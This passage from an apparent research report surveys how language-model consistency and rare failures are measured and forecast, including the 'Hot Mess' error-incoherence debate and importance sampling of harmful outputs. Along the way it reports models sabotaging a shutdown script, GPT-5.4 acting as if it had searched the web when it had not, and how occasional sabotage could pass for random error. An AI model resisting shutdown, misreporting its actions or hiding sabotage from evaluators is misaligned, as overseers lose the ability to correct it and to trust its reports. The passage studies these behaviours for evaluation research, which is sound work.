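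Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Suppose the correct answer is B and a model writes "the second option." A scoring program that accepts only the letter will mark this wrong, so a prompt that encourages full sentences will make the model appear less capable. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Scores varied much less between templates when another language model judged the meaning of each answer than when scoring relied on rigid matching or compared the probabilities of fixed answers. The ranking of the models was also more stable.

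This might also explain part of why rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench in the agent study. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to GAIA's more open-ended tasks, where a small misunderstanding can change the steps an agent takes. But GAIA's scoring also requires a nearly exact match with a short answer, while τ-bench checks the final database and ignores how the agent phrases its replies. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

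Changing the scoring doesn't remove the whole effect of wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues still attributed a large part of the variance to wording, though some of that part may have been due to chance. An evaluator can separate the two by running each of several wordings several times and comparing their average scores. Rewording can also change how often a model produces harmful output, and measuring that change takes larger samples when such output is rare.

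### Estimating results for many wordings

Testing a model on 1,000 questions under each of 100 wordings takes 100,000 answers. An evaluator limited to 2,000 answers could test each wording on 20 questions, but the scores would be very noisy. Even if the model's true accuracy were 80% under every wording, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The 5% quantile, below which only one wording in twenty should fall, would appear to be around 65% instead of 80%.

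PromptEval, which Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this problem by using the results for all wordings together. In its simplest form, it assumes that

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(d − w))

where w measures how much a wording helps and d how difficult a question is. The method has four steps:

1. The evaluator runs the model on a small, scattered selection of the possible pairs of wordings and questions.
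2. The software estimates every w and d from those results. A wording that happened to get easy questions receives less credit for its correct answers.
3. It uses the formula to predict the missing results, then combines predictions and observations into an average score for each wording.
4. It sorts the averages from lowest to highest and reads off the quantiles.

More elaborate versions also use features of the wordings and questions. On MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated quantiles across 100 prompt templates with no more answers than two ordinary evaluations need, about 2% of the full number.

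The simple formula assumes that if a wording helps with one question, it helps with all of them. The estimates can be wrong if a phrase improves answers about law but worsens answers about arithmetic. The quantiles also apply only to the kind of wordings in the sample, so results from a hundred ordinary templates are little help in predicting how a model will respond to a very unusual request.

### Predicting which tasks will fail

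A forecast for each task is more useful to an operator than an overall failure rate, because the operator can send risky tasks to a person. In 2025 Pacchiardi and colleagues released PredictaBoard, a benchmark for such forecasts. It evaluates a language model together with an assessor, a separate program that reads each question and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. The operator accepts the model's answer only when this estimate is above a chosen threshold.

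PredictaBoard measures how many questions the operator must reject to keep errors below a given limit. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the operator will tolerate an error rate of 5%. If the 600 questions the assessor rates most likely to be answered correctly include 30 errors, the operator can use the model for 60% of the work. A less accurate model with a better assessor might be usable for more of the work.

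Answer noise limits how well any assessor can predict failures. A perfect assessor could identify every task that Model A fails, but it would have no basis for telling Model B's tasks apart, so rejecting some of them wouldn't lower Model B's error rate.

Rabanser and colleagues tested a simpler signal by asking each agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. They distinguished calibration from discrimination. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the failures. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

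Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened for some of the newest models. Princeton's discrimination scores for the 15 agents range from 0.54 to 0.75. The agents gave their confidence after finishing, so these ratings could help an operator decide which results to check, but not which tasks to assign.

### From today's model to the next one

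All these methods describe an existing model or predict its answers to questions it hasn't yet been given. PromptEval, for example, needs some answers from the model it evaluates. Predicting how consistent the next model will be is a different problem, and none of these studies attempted it.

Princeton's table allows a rough comparison between forecasting outcome consistency and forecasting accuracy. Someone who guessed the group average for all 15 agents would typically be off by 0.08 for outcome consistency and 0.20 for accuracy. The two errors are much closer in relative terms. Inconsistency, which is one minus the consistency score, averages 0.27, so an error of 0.08 is about 31% of it. The corresponding figure for accuracy is 36%.

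Knowing an agent's accuracy improves the guess. The most inconsistency an agent with accuracy p can show is 4p(1−p). Assuming every agent shows about 33% of this maximum cuts the typical error from 0.08 to 0.05. The 33% comes from a fit to the same 15 agents, and their accuracies are averages over two benchmarks, so this does not test a real forecast. The four most accurate agents were all more consistent than the formula implies, which suggests the formula would underestimate the consistency of a stronger successor.

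Two versions of one model in *EarthRecord* show how such a forecast can fail. GPT-6 Sol averaged 88.6% and gave mixed results on 20 of the 226 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol's average fell to 83.9%, so scaling by p(1−p) would have predicted mixed results on about 27 questions. The actual number was 11, though chance may account for part of the difference. Assuming no change, and so predicting 20 again, would have been more accurate than using the new average.

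To test such forecasts properly, a forecaster could publish an expected consistency score before a model's release, and an evaluator could then run a benchmark several times to check it.

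## Whether errors become more random as models improve

A forecaster may want to know how a future model will fail as well as how often, because a second attempt or a majority vote can correct many random mistakes but not consistent ones. Researchers have tried to measure what share of models' errors is random and whether that share follows a trend. They disagree, largely because different measures of randomness give opposite trends on the same data.

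### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose someone asks a model the same numerical question many times. The average squared error of its answers has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their average. If the correct answer is 10 and the model answers 12 and 14 equally often, its average is 13, so the squared bias is 9, the variance is 1, and the mean squared error is their sum, 10.

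Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance summed over all questions / error summed over all questions

A score of 0 means the model repeats its mistakes exactly, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency. The example above scores 0.1. Error-incoherence measures the makeup of the errors, not their number, so a model can make fewer errors than its predecessor and still score higher.

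For a pass/fail task with success probability p, the error is 1−p, the squared bias is (1−p)² and the variance is p(1−p). The task's error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, its pass rate. Model A from the start of this report, which always fails the same tenth of its tasks, scores 0, while Model B, which fails every task one time in ten, scores 0.9. Hägele and colleagues use this version for the software tests in programming tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly use a version based on cross-entropy, the kind of loss developers use in pretraining.

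### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 models. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU, SWE-bench (500 real software faults for an agent to repair) and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they varied the example questions in the prompt, using ten random sets with three attempts each, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as differences between repeated attempts.

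They then grouped the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning and calculated error-incoherence for each group. It rose with reasoning length on every kind of task, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions the agent took. Some safety questions had no fixed answer options, so the researchers converted each written answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much those lists varied. This variance also rose with reasoning length, with a few exceptions.

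Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one. The pattern would then reflect the questions rather than the models. Uncertainty may also lengthen the reasoning, if a model that wavers between two answers writes more before settling on one. Consistent with this last explanation, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA.

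Combining several attempts lowered it much more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment can't average its attempts.

### Model size and the prediction of accidents

The relationship with model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed flat or rose, with a lot of noise, on the hardest. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

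A rising share doesn't require rising variance. Hägele and colleagues describe bias and variance with separate power laws, in which each falls as the number of parameters N grows:

bias² = a/N^α and variance = b/N^β

Suppose squared bias and variance each make up half the error of a small model, and they shrink as power laws in model size with exponents α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. In a model ten times larger, squared bias falls by 68% and variance by 50%. The total error falls by 59%, but error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 0.50 to 0.61. This share is harder to extrapolate than the error, because the direction of its trend depends on the difference between two fitted exponents. If α and β are nearly equal, a small mistake in either can turn a predicted rise into a fall.

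Two further findings suggested that more capable systems are more incoherent. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. These rankings are the impressions of 11 people, and they concern coherence in the everyday sense, not the share of error due to variance.

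From these results, Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their argument relies mainly on the length result, which they call their "most robust finding". More capable models will take on longer tasks, and longer tasks produce more incoherent errors. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about mistakes in the goals developers train for, and less about a model that competently pursues a goal nobody trained it to have.

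### Equal consistency, opposite scores

Critics objected soon after publication. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, though it almost never errs. He also argued that the results for model size were mixed at best and could not support conclusions about superintelligent AI. Sohl-Dickstein, the senior researcher on the original paper, replied that such a model would be safer than one with the proportions reversed, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change from run to run. He agreed that parts of the blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it to clarify that the measure concerns only the makeup of errors. He still called the length result "extremely robust" and described the relationship with intelligence as complex.

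In October, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) made a more specific objection to the cross-entropy version. That version represents each multiple-choice answer as a probability of almost 1 for the chosen letter and 10⁻¹² for each of the others. It then finds the model's central answer with a geometric mean, which multiplies n probabilities together and takes the nth root. If 19 of 20 answers are A and one is B, the geometric mean is about 0.25 for A and 4 × 10⁻¹² for B. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, A has a probability of almost 1. The central answer is therefore the model's most common answer, and its other answers have almost no effect.

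This gives a simple approximation for one question:

error-incoherence ≈ (share of answers that differ from the most common one) / (share of answers that are wrong)

Two models that each give their most common answer 95% of the time are equally consistent, but their error-incoherence can differ greatly. If the most common answer is correct, the bias is zero, and the 5% of answers that differ from it are the only wrong ones, so error-incoherence is about 1. If the most common answer is wrong and the rest are correct, 5% of answers differ from it but 95% are wrong, so error-incoherence is about 0.05.

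Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options. The last column here follows from their vote counts:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Answers that differ from the most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 11% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 56% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 67% |

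A model that is right eight times out of nine scores higher than one that guesses. The Brier score, another measure Hägele and colleagues report, uses an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean. With an ordinary average, the two scores in the 95% example change little, to 0.95 and 0.05.

Error-incoherence correctly indicates that a majority vote would fix nearly all the errors of the model that is usually right and make the model that is usually wrong even worse. But it does not measure how erratic a model is.

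The same arithmetic can make error-incoherence rise with model size. Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer every time to 40 of 100 questions and answers the other 60 correctly on 90% of attempts. Its total error is 46%, of which 6 points are random, so its error-incoherence is 0.13. A larger model always fails five of the questions and answers the other 95 correctly on 95% of attempts. Its total error is 9.75%, of which 4.75 points are random, so its error-incoherence is 0.49. That is almost four times the small model's score, even though the larger model makes fewer systematic errors and fewer random ones.

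Graham and colleagues then reanalyzed the original data with four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, which is zero if they are all the same and highest if they are spread evenly across the options
- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. The other four measures were lower for the largest models in both of these families and in Llama 3. The same was true on GPQA. Sohl-Dickstein wrote his reply months before this reanalysis, so it doesn't address these results.

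Both calculations can be correct despite the reversal, because random errors can become rarer while making up more of the errors that remain. The reversal also doesn't show a trend in consistency beyond what the rise in accuracy alone would produce.

### Ambiguity and indifference

Graham and colleagues identify two reasons why even a perfectly coherent model can vary its answers. One is that instructions can be ambiguous. In an earlier experiment, reasoning models that were told to allow themselves to be shut down often sabotaged the shutdown script so they could finish their task. Most of this apparent self-preservation disappeared when other researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, so different attempts had probably interpreted the unclear instructions differently.

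The other reason is indifference. A model with no preference about which country's citizens to save still has to name a country when researchers force it to choose, and trivial cues may decide which. When one study added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A commenter on RobertM's post adds a third case, games in which the best strategy is to act at random.

To exclude these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another whether the finder of a lost wallet may keep the cash. They collected 20 answers to each question from each model and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into positions that no single person could sincerely hold at once. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the spread is the entropy

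H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and e^H is the effective number of positions. It is 1 if all 20 answers are compatible, about 1.2 if one answer contradicts the other 19, and 2 if the answers split evenly between two positions.

The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, they took a single position on 71% to 94% of questions. Narrowly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 were far less stable. A version trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. The original GPT-4.1 described itself the same way every time. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored normal consistency in two versions trained on politically slanted answers about economics.

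Researchers use such fine-tuned models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, so this instability matters for forecasting. A model that gives harmful answers 30% of the time might have a harmful aim on every attempt but act on it only occasionally, or it might switch between incompatible characters. The spread measured in these models may also be a poor guide to models with ordinary training. Some of the instability may simply be damage from fine-tuning, since the two least consistent versions also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

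The test does not settle the dispute with Hägele and colleagues because it does not cover long tasks. The questions are short, and Graham and colleagues ran the reasoning models with reasoning switched off or set low. Twenty samples can also miss rare contradictions. A model that contradicts itself in 14% of its answers to a question still has about a 5% chance of giving 20 consistent ones.

### Whether the wrong answers are alike

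Sohl-Dickstein argues that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently reach an outcome its developers did not want. That holds only if the AI acts on the goal most of the time. If it sabotaged 5% of its tasks, always in the same way, and completed the rest correctly, it would score about 1 and look purely random. To detect the pattern, an evaluator has to compare the errors with one another.

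Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, made this kind of comparison. He used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without written reasoning. This allowed him to change the reasoning while keeping the weights the same. He collected eight answers to each question on five benchmarks and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

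collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a. If a model gives four wrong answers, three of them "7" and one "9", the index is 6/12, or 0.5.

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on. For the smaller model, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions that a model answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. Because the two modes therefore failed on different questions, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only questions that both modes had answered wrongly at least twice. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

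This seems to contradict the finding that longer reasoning makes errors more random, but the two studies made different comparisons. Althoubi switched reasoning on or off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning by models that were already reasoning. The studies also used different measures. Error-incoherence counts a switch between right and wrong answers as variance, while the collision index covers only wrong answers.

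Other studies also find repeated errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several simple math problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. They counted a failure only when a majority vote over repeated answers was wrong. This filters out most random errors, so the 82% figure describes the errors that voting can't fix.

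*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of GPQA questions for every participant who tested it. Part of this consistency came from the order of the answer options, since accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer as one another. A vote among several good models may therefore correct fewer errors than their separate accuracies suggest.

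### Which trends hold up

On fixed sets of questions, larger models generally repeat their answers more reliably by all four of the alternative measures. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* when they asked each question ten times. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters typically answered 50% to 80% of questions consistently, and models with 50 to 80 billion seemed much more consistent. The trend may not hold for agents, since larger ones were often no more consistent than smaller ones in the Princeton tests.

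Longer reasoning is also linked to more scattered answers when scatter is measured by variance instead of error-incoherence. Variance equals total error multiplied by error-incoherence, and both were higher for questions that needed longer reasoning, so variance must have been higher too. For example, if error rises from 20% to 40% and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.6, variance rises from 10% to 24%. A forecaster can reasonably expect more variation on tasks that make a model reason for longer, whatever the cause.

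The evidence that the random share of errors rises with model size is much weaker. The increase appeared only on the hardest questions and not in every model family, and the measure can rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. These results are too limited to support a forecast for a model several times larger.

The length result alone is not enough to support the prediction of industrial accidents. Future models will attempt longer tasks, which should raise the random share of their errors. But tasks that are hard today will become easier for them, and on easy questions the random share fell as models grew. None of these experiments shows which effect will be larger.

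Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with known correct answers, where they believe the training goal matched the intended one. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong behavior, because a more capable model will pursue the mistaken goal more reliably.

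## Measuring failures that almost never occur

Ordinary testing can't measure a very low failure rate, because a test of practical size usually contains no failures. Low rates still matter because people use language models so much. A model that answers a million requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail about once a day. Evaluators can estimate some of these low rates with far fewer samples by deliberately making failures common and then correcting the estimate for that change. The correction has worked where they could check it, but they usually can't check it for the rarest harmful answers.

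### What a clean test can support

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

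Estimating the rate takes many more samples than putting an upper bound on it. With n samples and a true rate of p, the standard error is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p, so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. For a rate of one in a billion, that means about 100 billion samples, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

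Wu and Hilton (2024) gave an early description of this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. When the true rate is far below 1/n, the observed rate in n samples is almost always zero, so a test can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They argue that the difference matters because inputs that almost never occur in testing can become common later, for example when someone searches for them deliberately.

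The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Three million answers to 300 prompts support a claim about those prompts but provide very little evidence about others. OpenAI addresses this by testing on real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehavior. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

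The researchers' largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 in every 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so more conversations would not have fixed it.

### How importance sampling works

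Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. For a language model it has four steps:

1. The evaluator makes an altered version of the model that fails much more often.
2. The altered model answers the prompt many times, and the evaluator marks each answer as a failure or not.
3. For each failure, the evaluator divides the probability that the original model would give exactly that answer by the probability that the altered model would. This ratio is the answer's weight.
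4. The evaluator adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the total number of answers.

As a formula:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ hᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th answer from the altered model, and hᵢ is 1 if that answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The original model gives the answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered model with probability q(xᵢ). The evaluator can calculate a model's probability of giving any particular answer by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, even though the total probability of all harmful answers is unknown.

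Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful answers, X and Y, and the original model gives one or the other once in 10,000 attempts. The table compares two ways of altering the model:

| | Original model | Even alteration | Lopsided alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 0.006% | 12% | 20% |
| Probability of Y | 0.004% | 8% | 0.001% |
| Weight of X | | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| Weight of Y | | 0.0005 | 4 |

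With the even alteration, 500 answers contain about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 9% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise, and 500 ordinary answers would usually contain no failures.

The lopsided alteration makes failures just as common, but it almost never produces Y. The resulting estimates are correct on average, but individual estimates are rarely close. In 199 of 200 tests of this size, Y doesn't appear and the estimate is about 0.6 in 10,000, which is 40% too low. In the remaining test, Y appears once, which adds 4/500 to the estimate and makes it about 80 times too high.

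Yang and colleagues express the problem as a formula:

variance of the estimate = (μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

In this formula, μ is the true rate, r is the share of the altered model's answers that are failures, and χ² measures how unevenly the alteration raised the probabilities of different failures. It is zero if they all rose by the same factor. In the lopsided example, χ² is about 3,200, which makes the standard error almost six times the true rate, compared with about four and a half times for 500 ordinary answers.

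The samples may not reveal the problem. As long as Y doesn't appear, every failure in the lopsided test has the same weight, so the estimate looks stable. Yang and colleagues also note that the usual diagnostic, which checks how much the observed weights vary, can't detect a kind of failure that the altered model never produced.

Long answers make the weights harder to control because small differences in token probability multiply. If the original model gives every token of a 50-token answer 10% more probability than the altered model does, the answer's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

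### Tests with known answers

To check such estimates, researchers need events whose true rate they can establish independently. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, small enough to run billions of times. They asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely next one. The randomness came from the input, since the models always output their most likely token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true rates, selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

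Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that doesn't need to find any failures. This second method records the model's internal activity just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n records into n² artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so the combinations can be biased.

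Wu and Hilton still think such methods are worth developing, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Their scores also somewhat overstate how accurate all the methods would be in practice, because the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates using the known rates of other tokens. An evaluator investigating an unknown failure wouldn't have those rates.

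Yang and colleagues fixed the prompt and studied the model's varying output instead. They mainly studied how often a particular token appears in a continuation of up to 50 tokens, written by GPT-2 Small or a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. They could verify rates as low as one in a billion because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Adding up a token's probabilities along ordinary continuations gives its rate, even if the token never appears in them.

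The method used a separate altered model, trained for each event. For GPT-2 events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even after accounting for training the altered model, the method was about 950 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

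The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the best saving was elevenfold, and ordinary sampling took less compute for four of the five events tested. Those four were also more common, with rates above 1 in 15,000, so training wasn't worth the compute. Most harmful behavior is even more complicated and has no equivalent of the next-token shortcut for checking the result.

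### Harmful answers from five models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to actual safety failures. They began with ordinary sampling, giving five openly available models 313 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, first when each model gave only its most likely answer and then when it answered 10,000 times with normal randomness:

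| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were tied on the single-answer test. With a modest number of samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but beyond about 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. A forecaster who had only the single-answer results could not have predicted which model would have more rare failures.

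For each model, Angell and colleagues then built an altered version that was more likely to give harmful answers but otherwise stayed close to the original. They tuned it on a tenth of the requests to keep the weights stable. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. In a second experiment, on flattery and invented facts, the method needed about a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

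The comparison can't confirm much below that level. If a prompt's failure probability (the chance that one sampled answer is harmful) is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary answers have a 37% chance of containing no failure. Angell and colleagues left prompts with no observed failures out of the comparison. Even ten failures in 10,000 answers give a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 failures per thousand. Some of their estimates are as low as a few in a trillion, and nobody has checked these extrapolations.

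The researchers also had another language model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without trying to defeat the safety training. The rewordings often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. Many of the lower estimates are too small to verify, so the best evidence comes from a follow-up with ordinary sampling. For 100 of the requests, they collected 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B.

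These are the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical one would have a smaller effect. But a model with millions of users will receive many wordings of the same request, and a low failure rate for one wording is weak evidence about the others. Angell and colleagues therefore use per-prompt estimates to predict the risk from prompts they haven't tested.

### Rare responses to random prompts

Importance sampling of this kind requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models don't have. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only prompts and responses. They measured how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt, and how often it gets stuck repeating itself. Both failures waste computing power, and a program can detect them by counting.

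A failure rate over prompts is meaningful only if someone specifies how likely each prompt is. Eshra and colleagues draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and convert them into a string of 40 tokens, using a fixed rule based on how a small separate model represents tokens internally. This gives every string a definite probability, but the strings aren't a sample of what users write. The researchers therefore describe their results as controlled reference measurements, not estimates of how often the failures happen in use.

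To reach rare failures, they break one small probability into several larger ones. Qwen3-14B provides an example. They first ran 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of responses had at least 330 tokens. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, accepting a change only if the new response was also at least 330 tokens long, until they again had 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of the responses now had at least 562 tokens. After another round, 394 of 1,000 prompts produced the full 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is the product of the three shares:

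0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394 = 0.39%

This took 2,800 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs would have found about 11 failures, so the advantage is modest at this failure rate. It grows as failures become rarer.

On the same distribution of prompts, the rate of responses reaching 20,000 tokens ranged across the ten open-weight models from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which reached that length on all 200 prompts it received. Eshra and colleagues also tested two commercial models with reasoning effort set high, and found rates of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of that difference comes from a safety filter that blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude. If blocked prompts never produced long responses, Claude's rate among unblocked prompts was about 0.12%, still roughly a tenth of GPT-5.4's.

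The main results have no error bars. For the Claude estimate, the standard error would be about 17% of the rate if all the samples were independent. It is probably larger, because each new prompt is a modified copy of an earlier one. The researchers repeated four of their open-weight measurements five times each, and all four averages fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. The advertised results from as few as 200 runs cover only failures that happened on at least a tenth of prompts.

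The choice of prompt distribution can matter more than sampling error. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to generate the prompts, the estimated rate at which Qwen3.8-27B got stuck repeating itself fell from 5.0% to 0.09%. For Qwen3-14B, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 tokens cut the rate of very long responses from 1.0% to 0.09%. A tail rate measured on one set of prompts therefore can't be compared with a rate measured on another, or used directly as a forecast for real users.

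### When the judge errs more often than the model

A program can count tokens, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment. With thousands or millions of answers to assess, evaluators usually give this job to another language model, and its mistakes can outnumber the failures. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, then

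measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. A million answers will then produce about 1,001 flags, of which one is correct, so the measured failure rate will be about 1,000 times the true rate.

Subtracting the false alarms works only if the evaluator knows their rate precisely. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.11% instead of the assumed 0.10%, the leftover error is 100 per million, a hundred times the rate being measured. By the same 3/n rule, to show that the judge wrongly flags fewer than one harmless answer in a million, people would have to confirm that about three million answers are harmless and that the judge flagged none of them.

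Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, and a single false alarm can greatly inflate its estimate. In the earlier example with the even alteration, the altered model gives harmless answers 80% of the time and the original 99.99% of the time, so a typical harmless answer has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one of them in a test of 500, it adds 1.25/500, or about 0.25 percentage points, to the estimate. That is 25 times the true failure rate of 0.01%. Angell and colleagues name judge errors as a limitation of their method. Their comparison with 10,000 ordinary answers can't detect these errors, because the same judge assessed both sets.

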